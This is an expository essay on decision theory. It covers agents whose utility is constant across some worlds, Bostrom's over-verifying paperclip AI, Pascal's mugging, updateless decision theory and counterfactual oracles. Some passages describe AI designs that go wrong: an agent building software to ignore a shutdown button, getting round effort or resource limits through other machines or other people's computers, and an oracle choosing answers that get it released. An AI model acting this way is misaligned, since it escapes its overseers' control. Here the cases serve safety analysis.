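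Rounding can have the same effect as certainty. Computers commonly store numbers to about 16 significant digits, which leaves gaps of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ between neighbouring numbers near 5. If heads has a probability of 10⁻¹⁷, action A is worth 5 + 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ and action B is worth 5 + 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the computer rounds both to 5. A firm that relied on these figures would have no reason to prefer A. With a fee of zero, the values would be 10⁻¹⁶ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which the same computer would store as different numbers. The size of C can therefore affect an agent that rounds, although it makes no difference to an ideal agent.

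Even with a fee of zero, the computer would round a small enough probability down to zero. The smallest positive number in this format is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and around 140 independent witnesses who all said tails would reduce the probability of heads below that. The firm could avoid this by discarding the tails-worlds, rescaling the probabilities of the rest, and then comparing the conditional values of its actions.

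Many agents estimate expected utility by simulating random worlds. If heads-worlds have a probability of 0.005, such an agent would need 200 simulations on average to find one. At a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ it would need about 10³⁰, so in practice it would never find one and would have to directly generate the worlds that count. Tiny errors that made utility vary across the constant worlds could also outweigh everything at stake in the worlds that count.

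### What information is worth paying for

After the witness reports tails and forecasts rain, the firm might buy a perfect forecast from somebody else. That forecast would raise its expected profit in the remaining heads-worlds from 8 to 10, so it would pay up to 2 out of its profit on heads. A firm whose profit did not depend on the coin would pay only about 0.2, because it could already expect 9.8 by trusting the witness. Strong evidence against heads can therefore make the firm with the flat fee willing to pay more for information on other subjects, because it must replace the sources it now ignores.

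But that firm would pay nothing just to learn how the coin had landed, because sun hats are the better stock if it landed heads and the stock makes no difference if it landed tails. Under the contract with equal averages, action A is better on heads and action B is better on tails. With a fair coin, the firm expects 10 from B but would expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 12 = 11 if it could see the coin first, so it would pay up to 1 to do so.

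The firm with the flat fee may still want to ask about the coin to test the witness's reliability. Suppose the witness has forecast rain but hasn't yet mentioned the coin. On heads, the forecast is right with a probability of about 98%, so the firm plans to stock umbrellas. If it then asks about the coin, only a witness who answers at random could say tails in a heads-world, and the firm would then do better to stock sun hats. The chance of catching an unreliable witness this way is worth about 0.07 of the firm's profit on heads. If the coin actually landed tails, the witness will almost certainly say so, and the firm will stock sun hats even though it expects rain.

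## When the other worlds count a little

The firm with the flat fee would stop caring about its profit on heads only if it were certain that the coin had landed tails. If tails matters even slightly, evidence short of certainty can change its choice. Suppose that an action gains 100 in the worlds that count, where X is true, and loses 1 in the others. If p is the probability of X, the expected gain is 100p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than 1/101. At even odds the action is worth taking, but evidence that lowers p below 1/101 reverses the choice.

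| Strength of the evidence against X | Probability of X | Expected gain from the action |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1/2 | 49.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 1/11 | 8.2 |
| 100 to 1 | 1/101 | 0 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1/1,001 | −0.9 |

More generally, an action that gains G in X and costs c elsewhere is worth taking if the odds of X are greater than c/G. Evidence that is L times as probable in the other worlds as in X divides the odds of X by L. So it reverses the choice if

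L > (prior odds of X) × G/c.

As c approaches zero, the evidence needed grows without limit. With G = 100 and c = 1, a single report from the witness who is truthful with probability 0.99 would be enough, since the witness is 199 times as likely to say tails if the coin landed tails as if it landed heads.

The same threshold applies when an agent chooses which class of worlds to serve. Suppose the firm can build a factory that earns 100 on heads and nothing on tails, or one that earns 1 on tails and nothing on heads. With a fair coin it builds the first, and after evidence of 1,000 to 1 for tails it builds the second. Its utility function is the same in both cases, though an observer might think its aims had changed.

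The switch is gradual if the firm can divide its effort and each extra unit achieves less than the last. Suppose each factory's earnings are proportional to the square root of the effort spent on it. With even odds, the firm does best to spend 99.99% of its effort on heads. This falls to half when the evidence favors tails by 100 to 1, and to about 1% at 1,000 to 1.

The firm now also has a reason to find out how the coin landed. In the example with a gain of 100 and a cost of 1, learning the result is worth the smaller of 100p and 1 − p. That is 0.5 with a fair coin and 0.99 when p is 1/101, so the firm would pay almost twice as much to learn the result after 100-to-1 evidence as before.

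### How exact does the constancy have to be?

The rarer designers make X, the more nearly constant they have to make the agent's utility across the worlds they want it to ignore. With a one-in-a-million chance of heads, a difference in utility of just over two millionths on tails would reverse the firm's choice between A and B. If they rely on an event with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, they have to keep utility constant to about one part in 10³⁰ of what is at stake.

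A small departure from constancy can also be useful. The firm whose guarantor covered its losses accepted a bet that paid 1 on heads and cost 1,000 on tails, although the chance of heads was only one in a million. If the guarantor had made the firm bear a millionth of its own losses, the firm would have refused the bet, because tails would have cost it 0.001, about a thousand times its expected gain of 0.000001. Insurers use the same device when they make customers pay the first part of a claim.

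But the firm would then also stop acting as if heads were certain. If action A led to losses on tails 3 greater than B's, the firm's share of the difference would be 0.000003, more than A's expected advantage of 0.000002 on heads, so the firm would choose B. Designers can't set the firm's share high enough to rule out every ruinous bet without also affecting some ordinary choices.

### When the agent has almost certainly succeeded

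An agent may start with a goal whose achievement depends on what it does in nearly every world. Once it achieves the goal, its utility is constant in all the worlds where it really has succeeded, and varies only in the improbable worlds where it wrongly believes it has.

*Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals and the over-verification problem* discusses an example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Somebody tells a superintelligent AI to make exactly one million paperclips, hoping that a limited goal will stop it from using up the world's resources. The AI makes the paperclips, but it can't rule out that it has hallucinated them or has false memories. Bostrom argues that it may therefore always expect more utility from continuing to work and build infrastructure than from halting. Asking for fewer paperclips makes no difference. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary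 of Bostrom's chapter, an agent that wants only ten would still rather become more certain that there are ten than stop.

Suppose the AI has counted its paperclips once, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the count was wrong. Its utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. Each recount corrects nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

| Recounts so far | Chance that the number is wrong | Gain from one more recount |
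|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.0000009 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000009 |

Here X is the event that the first count was wrong. If the count was right, the AI gets utility 1 whether it stops or carries on, so long as it leaves the paperclips alone. If the count was wrong, a recount helps. So the AI, though nearly certain that recounting is pointless, recounts for the same reason that the firm takes action A.

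Recounting alone doesn't explain why the AI would want infrastructure. But suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault in its sensors or memory that would mislead every recount in the same way. After five recounts, an ordinary mistake is no more likely than this fault. After eight, the fault accounts for 99.9% of the remaining doubt, so more recounts would achieve almost nothing. The AI would do better to build new sensors and separate computers to check its own memory. Like the firm that heard from three witnesses, it plans for a far-fetched explanation because it has nearly ruled out the ordinary ones.

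People rarely behave like this. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* points out that most of us have several aims, so endlessly checking whether we had achieved one would take time from the others. But other aims hold an AI back only if pursuing certainty would make it worse at achieving them. An AI that wanted a designer suit and bag and an expensive watch could acquire all three and then devote itself to checking whether they were fakes.

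### Thresholds, costs and limits

Loosening the goal so that any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 counts as success doesn't fix the problem. It reduces the AI's initial doubt, but any doubt that remains is still the only thing the AI can affect.

It would be better to apply the threshold to the probability of success. An agent that "satisfices" accepts any plan that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. If the AI accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, it can stop after the first count. But covering the Earth with computers also meets that threshold, so the rule permits it too. Before the AI has made any paperclips, it might even find it convenient to build another machine that maximises the probability of success and let that machine do the work. The designers would have to add a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as taking the one that uses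 the fewest resources, and then find a way to measure resource use.

With such a measure, the designers may not need the threshold. Suppose each recount lowers utility by 0.000001. The AI stops after two recounts, because a third would gain only 0.0000009. Even certainty would then add only 0.000001, so the AI would reject any larger project with a penalty above that. The penalty for resource use is small enough that making the paperclips can still be worthwhile. It makes utility slightly less constant across the worlds where the AI has succeeded, so the AI has to weigh the resources it uses against its remaining doubt. This works only for the resources that the designers include. If they penalize the AI for using its own computing time but not other people's computers, it has a reason to use those computers.

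Designers can limit the AI's effort without weighing effort against success. If they allow ten recounts, the AI makes all ten, since stopping early gains it nothing, and then it has to stop. But a limit on the AI's own work doesn't cover machines that it builds. In the worlds where the count is still wrong, a second machine that carried on after the tenth recount would help. The agent that Soares and colleagues described, which wrote software that ignored the shutdown button, exploited a similar gap.

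*Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* recommends limiting goals in time as well as in scale. In an example it takes from J. Dmitri Gallow, an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow thought that such an AI would have no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the milk. But after delivering the milk, the AI might convert the Earth into computers to confirm that it had done so. If its goal is instead to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing it does after that time can affect whether it achieves that goal.

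The deadline works by making utility constant in every remaining world, including those where the delivery failed. But the AI also has to be certain of the time. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that its clock is fast, its actions still matter in the worlds where the clock is fast and the milk has not arrived, so it has a reason to keep working. The AI could have the same doubt about whether it had used up a limit on effort. A deadline is more reliable if something outside the AI switches the AI off.

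The article also argues that a recurring goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, is fairly safe. Taking over the Earth to check this year's paperclips might cause a geological disaster or provoke human resistance, either of which could stop next year's production. According to the article, these dangers are more probable than a miscount after thousands of recounts. They give the AI a reason not to seize the Earth, but quiet checks that use few resources carry no such danger, so the AI might still make a great many of them.

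### Bounded value and unbounded value

An agent that cares about more than paperclips faces the same problem if there is an upper limit to how good the world can be. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a utopia whose historians believe that the past was as good as the present. They can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation hid a terrible past. The utopians can adopt a policy that modestly benefits everyone if the past was good, or one that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

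Suppose the upper limit is 1 and the conspiracy theory has a probability of 2%. If the past was good, the world has a value of 0.999999, so benefiting everyone can add at most 0.000001. If the past was terrible, the world has a value of only 0.5, and benefiting a few people might add 0.0001. The second policy then has an expected value of 0.000002, about twice the most the first could have. Beckstead and Thomas find this strange, because a benefit to everyone alive seems important however good the past was. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives a similar example in which an upper limit makes a small chance of creating a few happy lives better than a large chance of creating many.

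Removing the limit creates a different problem. Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems like a good trade. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

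Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have one of three unwelcome features. It may be "timid", which means passing up some enormous increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability. It may be "reckless", which means giving up any guaranteed payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. Or it may allow one option to be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. Philosophers also call recklessness "fanaticism", and Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines an argument for it from Beckstead and Thomas's work and a related one from Wilkinson.

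The paperclip AI and the dying person both act on tiny probabilities, but for different reasons. The AI had at most 0.0001 at stake in its doubts, and it acted on them because nothing competed with them. A small penalty for doing so is enough to stop it. But the devil can overcome any fixed penalty by offering the dying person more years, because the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink. An upper limit on value would make the dying person refuse some of the exchanges, but such a limit also makes the utopians worry about a conspiracy.

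### Strong evidence for something almost impossible

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considers what an agent should do when it gets strong evidence for a hypothesis it had given a tiny probability. A stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magical powers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). A common rule halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits gets about one chance in a million. But a googolplex takes few bits to describe, so the rule doesn't make the stranger's offer nearly improbable enough to offset the number of lives. Worse, there are infinitely many hypotheses with still larger payoffs, and the sum that defines expected utility doesn't converge.

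One reply, which Yudkowsky takes from the economist Robin Hanson, adds a "leverage penalty". Only a few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the prior probability of being one of them should be roughly 1/N. This makes it reasonable to ignore the stranger, but it may also make it reasonable to ignore strong evidence that the stranger is honest. Suppose the stranger opens a fiery gap in the sky. No human experience could be a googolplex times as likely if the stranger is honest than if the stranger is lying, because the chance that somebody's neurons rearranged themselves to produce the same experience is greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls a person who remains unmoved a "Pascal's Muggle". Such a person would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

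The person may still have a reason to pay, even while convinced that the stranger is lying. If the gap in the sky favors an honest offer by a billion to one, the probability of an honest offer rises from 1/N to about a billion divided by N. With N lives at stake, paying five dollars saves an expected billion lives. N cancels out, so only the strength of the evidence matters.

Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspicious and thought that if he saw the sky open, he should reconsider the prior itself. An agent with sound probabilities should almost never give something a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then get evidence of 10¹⁰ to 1 in its favour. If this happens, the agent would do better to ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks or the original number was a mistake than to move to 10⁻⁹⁰. He considered the problem far from solved. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*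 also defends a prior that penalises large utilities, though it concedes that an agent with such a prior might still take some long shots.

Reconsidering a prior could change what a nearly indifferent agent does. Suppose an agent gives X a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and its stake in the other worlds is 10⁻²⁰ of its stake in X, so it serves the other worlds. Evidence favoring X by a billion to one would raise the probability to 10⁻²¹, which is still too low to change its choice. But if the evidence persuaded the agent that its 10⁻³⁰ was a mistake and the probability should be 1%, it would switch to serving X. If its utility were exactly constant across the other worlds, it would have served X from the start at either probability.

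### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could avoid chasing remote possibilities by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Kosonen describes thresholds that later writers proposed. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton (2019) suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the threshold may reasonably differ between people.

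The rule would backfire for the firm with the flat fee. If the firm ignored a one-in-a-million chance of heads, it would have no preference between A and B, like the firm whose computer rounded both values to 5. Raising A's profit on heads from 10 to ten million would not change this, because an agent that excludes a state becomes insensitive to the value of outcomes within it, as Barrington (2022) observes in *Deontological decision theory*.

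This indifference is hard to defend, because A is better than B on heads and no worse on tails. Defenders of discounting can use the ignored outcomes to break ties. Beckstead and Thomas formulate a version called "tail discounting", which sets aside the best and worst outcomes of each option if they are improbable enough, and consults them only when the options are otherwise equal. But for the firm, A and B are always otherwise equal, so it compares 10 with 8 and chooses A, as it would without discounting. The paperclip AI would likewise continue to recount if it used its remaining doubts to break ties. So for an agent with exactly constant utility, discounting removes every reason to act unless the ignored outcomes break ties, in which case it changes nothing.

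Discounting is more useful to an agent whose other worlds count a little. Suppose an action gains a billion on heads and costs 1 on tails, and heads has a probability of one in ten million. The expected gain is about 99, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the action and almost certainly loses 1. The agent would decline if it used either Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's.

However, it is hard to say which probabilities the agent should ignore. Beckstead and Thomas note that if the threshold is 0.00001, an agent with unbounded values will still give up any guaranteed payoff for a 0.000011 chance of something good enough, which seems just as objectionable. How finely the agent divides up the possibilities also matters. If the paperclip AI has a 10% chance of having miscounted, but there are a million equally likely ways to miscount, each has a probability of one in ten million.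 An AI that applied Condorcet's threshold to each would ignore them all and have no reason to recount even once.

Small risks can also add up over many choices. Suppose a human checks only one in 200,000 of the customers at the concert venue. This is below Condorcet's threshold, so the robot would ignore the possibility of a check each time it served a drink. If its reward was constant for unchecked customers, it would have no reason to refuse anyone. But over a million customers, there would be about five checks on average, and at least one would be almost certain. Kosonen gives an example with higher stakes, in which many separate defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid. If each operator ignores this chance, nobody tries, even though together they would almost certainly have succeeded.

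Tail discounting avoids the difficulty of how finely to divide outcomes, but it has others. According to Cibinel (2023), any precise version of discounting leads either to verdicts much like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences. Kosonen emphasises that compound gambles can push a probability below the threshold, and shows that agents who discount in this way can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the firm earns its profit only if it wins two draws, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Before the first draw, its overall chance is one in a million, so it would sell its right to the profit for almost nothing. If it then won the first draw, its chance would be 1 in 1,000, and it would pay a good deal more to buy the right back.

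## Worlds already ruled out: updateless choice

If the firm opens the box, sees tails and treats this as certain, conditioning rules out every heads-world and leaves it no reason to prefer A to B. Some decision theorists think an agent should keep choosing by the probabilities it had before it looked. Such an agent, called updateless, chooses the policy that is best by its prior probabilities and keeps to it after learning which world is actual. It may therefore give something up in the actual world for the sake of a world it knows is not actual.

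### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives the standard example. Omega, an honest being that can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Omega now appears, explains all this, and says that the coin landed tails.

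| Policy after tails | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff before the toss | Payoff once the agent knows it was tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the paying policy is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying is simply a loss.

Nesov's setup excludes the easy reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if it refused Omega. Omega will never return, so the agent can't gain from a reputation for paying. It also can't hope that a copy of itself collects the $10,000 in another quantum branch, because the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them.

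The example also works with an imperfect predictor. If Omega predicts either policy correctly with probability r, the policy of paying raises the chance of the prize on heads from 1 − r to r. Before the toss, that policy is better if (2r − 1) × $10,000 is more than $100, that is, if r is above 50.5%.

Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, while updateless decision theory recommends paying.

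### Choosing a policy instead of an action

An agent that conditions on its evidence rules out the heads-worlds before it compares paying with refusing. In the remaining worlds, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so it refuses.

An updateless agent starts with policies, each of which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. It works out the expected utility of each policy from its prior probabilities and picks the best. Only then does it use its observation, to look up which action the policy assigns to it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

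EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), with the sum taken over all possible histories E.

Here M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. If f* is the best policy, an agent that observes o does f*(o). The observation determines which of the policy's actions the agent takes, but it doesn't change M.

The theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the agent as a program and each possible world as a larger program that may run it. If nothing in some world depends on what the agent does after a given observation, that world adds the same amount to the value of every option. The agent can then ignore that world without setting its probability to zero, much as the firm could ignore its fee.

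An updateless agent can respond to evidence in the usual way. Suppose that what it does after a coin lands heads affects only the heads-worlds, and what it does after tails affects only the tails-worlds. The expected utility of a policy is then the sum of one part for heads and one for tails, so the best action after tails is the one the agent would choose by conditioning on tails. In one of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls without replacement from an urn with five red and five white ones. Before each draw, it states the probability of red and receives a score that rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, which matches Bayes' rule.

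Old probabilities alone also don't solve the firm's problem. Once it has seen tails for certain, even an updateless firm has no reason to prefer A, because its choice no longer affects its profit on heads and it receives 5 on tails whatever it chooses. It would have a reason if its profit on heads depended on what it would do after tails. For example, if a customer on heads would do business only with a firm that he predicted would take A after tails, the updateless firm would take A after tails.

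### How updateless choice differs from constant utility

The updateless agent and an agent whose utility is constant on tails both pay Omega, giving up money in the actual world for a gain on heads, but the updateless agent wants money on tails too. In the table, the two agents differ only in their utility functions. Both know that the coin landed tails, and both choose policies by a prior that gives heads a probability of 1/2.

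| Offer after tails | Effect on heads | Effect on tails | Updateless agent that wants money in both branches | Updateless agent with constant utility on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega $100 | +$10,000 | −$100 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Pay Omega $20,000 | +$10,000 | −$20,000 | Declines | Accepts |
| Burn $100 | None | −$100 | Declines | Indifferent |
| Pick up $100 | None | +$100 | Accepts | Indifferent |

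The first agent accepts a loss on tails only if it is linked to a gain on heads that makes up for it. At a prior probability p of heads, this agent would pay $100 for the prize only if p were above 1/101. The second agent would pay any sum at any positive p. If the second agent conditioned on tails instead, it would be indifferent to all four offers.

The two agents also respond differently to inconclusive evidence. The firm that could build a factory earning 100 on heads or one earning 1 on tails chose the second after seeing evidence of 1,000 to 1 for tails. An updateless firm that wants profit in both branches also chooses the second. With a fair coin, it would see this evidence 1,000 times as often on tails as on heads, which outweighs the first factory's 100-to-1 advantage in earnings. A firm whose utility is constant on tails builds the first factory instead.

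### Probability as a measure of caring

The updateless agent's prior is hard to interpret as a set of beliefs. After Omega's announcement the agent knows that the coin landed tails, but the heads-worlds still have a weight of 1/2 in its calculations. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four accounts of what such weights might be:

- beliefs about which possible world is the only real one
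- beliefs about which world the agent is in, if all of them are real
- degrees of reality, if some worlds are more real than others
- how much the agent cares about each world, if all of them are real.

All four seem arbitrary to Dai. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but nobody can write one down without putting some information into it. He leans towards the last account because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. On this account, the agent that pays Omega has learned which branch it is in, but still cares about the other branch as much as before.

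This seems to erase the distinction between disbelief and indifference. The deluded firm gives the tails-worlds no weight, which now means that it doesn't care about them, much like the firm with the flat fee. The remaining difference was that only the deluded firm would be surprised to see tails. But Matolcsi (2026) argues in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that even surprise is a matter of betting, because anticipating an event means spending time planning for it, and we are surprised when we end up in a situation we haven't planned for. By that standard, the firm with the flat fee would be surprised too, since it gains nothing by planning for tails.

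Giving tails no weight differs from having constant utility in tails if the firm can influence the coin. Dai assigns weights to whole programs, and the agent's choices affect only how each program runs. If a coin is already in its box, heads and tails belong to different programs, and giving the tails-programs no weight leads to the same choices as constant utility in them. If the firm can still tamper with the coin, a single program can end in heads or tails depending on what the firm does. A firm that gives no weight to programs where an untouched coin would land tails has no reason to tamper, but the firm with a fee of 5 does. So caring can replace belief only for facts the agent can't influence.

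A reader objected that if weights are a matter of taste, people might as well care only about worlds where everything turns out as they wish. Dai replied that people don't actually care about worlds this way, and that they have no more reason to change their weights than to change their utility function so that everything has infinite utility. He asked whether the reader, if convinced that all possible worlds were real, would put all his money into lottery tickets. If not, Dai argued, the reader already cared more about simple, orderly worlds. The reader called this a good point but added that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed.

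This dispute was still open in 2026. *PSA* (2026) describes two camps and finds serious drawbacks in both. One favours an objective prior, usually one that gives simpler worlds more weight, and the other favours a "caring measure". A simplicity prior, for example, seems to imply that we should care more about people who are easier to locate in the universe. Matolcsi adds that simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe the world, and a world with Bigfoot in the next room is simple in a strange enough language. He doesn't think betting odds provide a general definition, since the value of a prize may depend on the event. Ten dollars, for instance, is worth little if the event is hyperinflation. For philosophically confusing questions, he prefers to ask which decision is at stake.

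### Should the agent pay?

The main argument for paying is that, before the toss, the agent would have wanted to commit to it. At that point, an agent that conditions would give up to $4,950 for a device that forced it to pay Omega. After tails, it would give up to $100 to have the device removed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency and considers it a problem for AI safety, because an inconsistent AI has an incentive to modify itself, which is inherently risky.

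In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a reader raised philosophers' standard reply that a "sophisticated" agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It knows it will refuse Omega, so it never makes a plan it later breaks. Dai answered that, given the chance before the toss, such an agent would still turn itself into one that pays. But his answer shows only that the agent should prepare for coins whose results it doesn't yet know. Nesov's agent hears about the game after it has already lost, so a defender of paying must say that the agent should honour a commitment it never made.

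Refusal looks worse in a symmetrical version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. However, an evidential agent that cares only about the actual branch may also pay, since paying is good evidence that it would have paid after the other result. So the symmetrical game doesn't show that an agent should care about worlds it has ruled out.

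The main argument against paying is that anyone asked for the $100 only loses by paying. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) makes a similar argument against a related theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, using a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and people who take both usually leave with $1,000, but anyone looking at the boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both. The critique concludes that taking both is rational. By the same reasoning, the expected gain of $4,950 makes it good to be the kind of agent that pays, but does not show that paying is rational after tails. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating paying as something like cooperation with one's past self, separate from the theory of rational choice. This keeps the recommendation to pay and avoids the dispute about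 whether paying is rational.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) considers a version in which Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in every week in which it predicted a payment. The prior weights of the two branches never change, so an updateless agent keeps paying. By the hundredth week it has handed over $10,000. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first would feel foolish by then.

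### Which prior?

The value of $4,950 assumes that the agent's prior gave the two results equal weight and contained nothing else that mattered. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the probability of 0.5 comes from, given that the agent learns of the coin and its result at the same time.

A reader of Nesov's post invented a rival called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. The paying policy is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the refusing policy is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Another reader put the threshold at 9/29, or 31%, but that calculation treats the payment as $1,000. Meeting Omega doesn't change the result, since an updateless agent doesn't revise p. Defenders of paying reply that nobody has more reason to expect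 a No-mega than a being that rewards payers, so the two roughly cancel out.

Demski argues that the problem is more general. A prior might give a 50% probability to being born in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone who would have conditioned on the evidence if born on Earth. If the game with Omega is certain on Earth, the policy of paying adds ½ × $4,950 to expected value there, so an agent that can see it is on Earth still refuses Omega if the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950. Agents need broad priors to learn what kind of world they are in, but a broad prior will probably contain many such worlds. An updateless agent with a broad prior may therefore fail to act on what it learns.

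As a remedy, Demski proposes letting the agent update eventually. At each time, it chooses updatelessly, using a prior updated on its older observations but not its recent ones. For example, an agent that updates on everything more than a year old would pay the weekly Omega for about 52 weeks, lose about $5,200, and then stop. It would still pay if Omega came back with a new coin.

An imaginary critic in Demski's essay replies that an updateless agent passes up a gain in the actual world only when its prior contains a good reason to. An agent that eventually updates ignores such reasons, and would want to modify itself to stop updating. Demski answers that a reason in the prior is good only if the prior is good. Suppose designers give an AI two candidates for the prior that humans would endorse, and one of them would lead to catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which is correct,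 use that one, and stop giving weight to the other. People are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. Nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent would keep its own decision theory either.

Updateless decision theory remains unfinished. Demski's summary on LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, still describes it as working well on well-defined problems that have a high prior probability, but "in some senses" failing to learn. Vanessa Kosoy was more optimistic in a 2021 interview with AXRP. She claimed that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe the world, basically solves counterfactual mugging and similar puzzles.

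### A digit of pi

Omega could use a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin, asking for $100 if the digit is 1 and offering $10,000 if it is 0. An agent that has not calculated the digit might give each value a probability of 1/2, so the policy of paying again seems to be worth $4,950. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is 1.

A world where the coin landed heads is at least coherent, but a world where this digit of π is 0 is a contradiction, so it is unclear what would happen there, including what Omega would do. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a theory of good decisions for agents embedded in their environments needs to handle such impossible suppositions, which they call counterpossibles. They discuss one approach based on graphical models and another based on searching for proofs.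 Dai's original theory assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities, without specifying how it should work.

The prior also becomes harder to choose. A faster computer might have known the digit from the start, given 0 no weight, and refused Omega. The decision therefore depends on how much calculation counts as part of the prior, and an agent that expects to meet Omega might seem to have a reason not to calculate. In the discussion of Soto's post, Yudkowsky denied that updateless agents need to avoid information. For such an agent, learning means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted, so knowing the digit does no harm. Soto agreed but said the agent still has to decide in advance which of its actions should depend on which information. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate.

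Another participant proposed a compromise: the agent updates on its own calculations but not on its observations. This agent pays when Omega tosses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of π that the agent has calculated. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and if it expected many games about π, it could build another agent that was bound to pay. Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp. He also pointed out that the agent would have to make any such commitment before it had thought much about the problem, so it might commit to something bad.

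## Predictors and planners that optimise for a counterfactual world

An updateless agent can act for the sake of a world it has ruled out, because its prior still gives that world some weight. Designers can also make an AI system act for a world other than the actual one, whatever its decision theory. They can reward it only if some rare event happens, so that its utility is constant in all other worlds. Or they can give it an altered model of the world and have it take the action that does best in that model.

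The firm and its coin show how these methods differ. The flat fee makes the firm choose for heads, but a firm that can tamper with the coin compares actions by P(X | a)(V(a) − C), so it may have a reason to change the probability of heads. Now suppose that there is no flat fee and the firm wants profit however the coin lands. Its planning software uses a model M in which the coin always shows heads, so it maximises

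E_M[u | a],

the expected utility of action a in the model. This formula contains no probability of heads, so the software sees no gain in tampering. But if the real coin shows tails, the software may recommend something the firm regrets, such as a factory that earns 10 on heads and loses 100 on tails. Conditioning on a rare event leaves the agent something to influence. Stipulating a model does not, but the resulting actions may not suit the real world.

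### An oracle with no stake in its readers

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. It can still affect the world through what people do after reading its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would give that answer, whatever the question. Its designers could remove this incentive by switching it off before anybody read the answer, but it would then have no incentive to give a useful answer either.

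Their "counterfactual oracle" avoids this problem with an erasure event E, which happens at random with a small probability. If E does not happen, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before people read its answer. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it and scores it against the true value once that is known.

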